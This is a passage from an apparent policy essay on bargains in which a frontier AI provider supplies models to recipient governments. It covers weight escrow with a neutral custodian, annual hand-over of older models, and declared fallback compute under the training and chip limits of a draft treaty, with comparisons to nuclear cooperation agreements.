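A provider could also give up its ability to withdraw part of the benefit. Microsoft made a limited commitment of this kind to Europe in April 2025. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft says it would take the US to court*, the company promised to store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland. InfoQ (2025) reports that Microsoft also promised to name European partners that could keep services running in an emergency. A year later, Microsoft's *One year on* (2026) said that the company's contracts with European governments and the European Commission now required it to contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe.

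A promise to sue is weaker than a promise to keep the service running. In June, a customer's lawsuit against the order was only a week old when the government withdrew the controls. Litigation protects better against a cutoff that lasts for years. The Swiss repository may be more useful, though its code would become outdated and insecure unless the partners had engineers to maintain it.

A restraint bargain could place a model's weights in escrow with a neutral custodian, who would release them only under agreed conditions. This has an advantage over a recipient's own fallback, which works equally well whether or not the recipient cheated, because the custodian can try to check for cheating before releasing the weights.

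The earlier example can show how much this could matter. The recipient loses 100 from a year without access and has an 80 percent chance of being caught if it cheats. Suppose it could use the weights to recover 90 percent of its loss.

| Arrangement | Honest recipient's loss after a wrongful cutoff | Expected penalty for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No escrow | 100 | 80 |
| Weights delivered outright | 10 | 8 |
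| Escrow, and the custodian judges correctly 90 percent of the time | 19 | 73 |
| Escrow, and the custodian judges correctly half the time | 55 | 44 |

If the provider delivers the benefits outright, the recipient has little to fear, but the provider can no longer threaten it with much. A good custodian can protect honest recipients almost as well while preserving most of the penalty for cheating. But a custodian who can only guess does hardly better than a simple fallback that recovers half the loss. Under that fallback, an honest recipient would lose 50, a cheat would expect to lose 40, and nobody would have to wait for a ruling.

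Even a good custodian might need months to investigate carefully, and the recipient would have no service in the meantime. If the custodian released the weights at once and later found that the recipient had cheated, it couldn't take them back. It could avoid both problems by running the model on its own machines and giving the recipient remote access during the investigation. The recipient would then depend on the custodian's reliability instead of the provider's, which it might well prefer.

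Developers would strongly object to depositing their best models. A repository of frontier weights would be an obvious target for spies, and a recipient that obtained the weights could use them as a starting point for work the bargain forbids. Developers might agree to deposit the previous generation instead, which would be safer but would add very little if open-weight models were already as good. Such a deposit would be most useful to a recipient whose agreement barred it from using Chinese models, because American open-weight models are further behind the frontier than Chinese ones.

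A provider could also hand over last year's model permanently each year and keep only the latest one revocable. If the older model provided 70 percent of the latest model's benefit, a recipient that was cut off would lose 30 percent at first and more as the older model aged. The provider would keep a modest threat that grew with time, and the recipient would never have to fear losing everything at once.

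### A declared fallback

If recipients will keep a reserve whatever the terms, the provider may do better to permit one it can inspect. The agreement could allow a declared fallback but limit whatever would help with breakout, much as Japan is allowed to keep a plutonium stock but has promised to reduce it. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues contains the most specific limits so far, although they wrote them for a worldwide halt, not for a bargain between a provider and its recipients. It measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations and counts chips by their equivalent in Nvidia H100s.

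| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Running existing models | Allowed |
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in a monitored facility |

These limits would allow a fallback, but a national one would have to be monitored. Sixteen H100s, the limit for an unmonitored site, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to run one copy of a trillion-parameter model if each parameter takes up one byte. That might serve a ministry's most sensitive work, but a service for a whole government would need far more. Scher and colleagues price 16 chips at about $500,000, so $100 million would buy around 3,200, or 200 times the limit.

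The training limits explain why the drafters would want inspectors there. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A cluster of 16 could complete the largest training run allowed without supervision in a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level. The 3,200 chips of a national fallback could reach it in under four days. The resulting model would be far behind today's frontier, since even DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that is already old, took about four times as much computation. But an annual inspection would be useless. Inspectors would need to be present continuously or rely on equipment that prevented the machines from training at all.

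Recipients might worry that inspectors with constant access could shut the machines down. The draft would have the coalition develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips, and a recipient could reasonably suspect that these would become a remote off switch. It might accept the controls if the agreement let inspectors report violations but not stop the machines. It would also want a guaranteed supply of replacement chips, since a provider could otherwise slowly destroy the fallback by refusing to sell any.

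Scher and colleagues admit that letting countries keep their chips may leave too little time to stop a country that breaks the agreement. If everyone gave up existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to let countries keep chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on verification and political will to make up for the shorter breakout time.

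The limits would be harder to maintain if the provider continued its own research. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years, a training run at the limit could produce a model that would have taken 27 times as much computation when the parties signed. Scher and colleagues address this by restricting research as well. A provider that kept publishing better methods would soon want a lower limit, while its recipients would want a higher one because they could see themselves falling further behind the frontier.

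Inspecting a declared site also reveals little about undeclared ones. In August 2026, for example, the Trump administration sent Congress a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that creates a possible path to uranium enrichment there after a two-year joint study. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that IAEA inspectors could visit covered sites at 24 hours' notice. But those sites would include only the places where the two countries cooperate, and Saudi Arabia wouldn't have to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more ways to look for hidden activities. An AI agreement with the same gap would let a recipient show inspectors a harmless fallback at a declared site while it trained a forbidden model elsewhere.

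Allowing one recipient more can also lead others to demand the same. *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026) notes that only two of the 26 American nuclear cooperation agreements, those with the Emirates and Taiwan, require the partner to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. The Emirates can ask to revise theirs if a neighbor gets better terms. A provider that allowed one friendly state a large training cluster would probably get the same request from several others, so setting a common limit at the start would be wiser.

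None of this would satisfy a recipient that wants to be free to resume frontier work, because that requires breakout capacity, which the limits exclude. A provider could instead offer a lawful exit, with a notice period long enough for both sides to renegotiate. The recipient could then leave without cheating, but it would have to restart frontier work almost from nothing.
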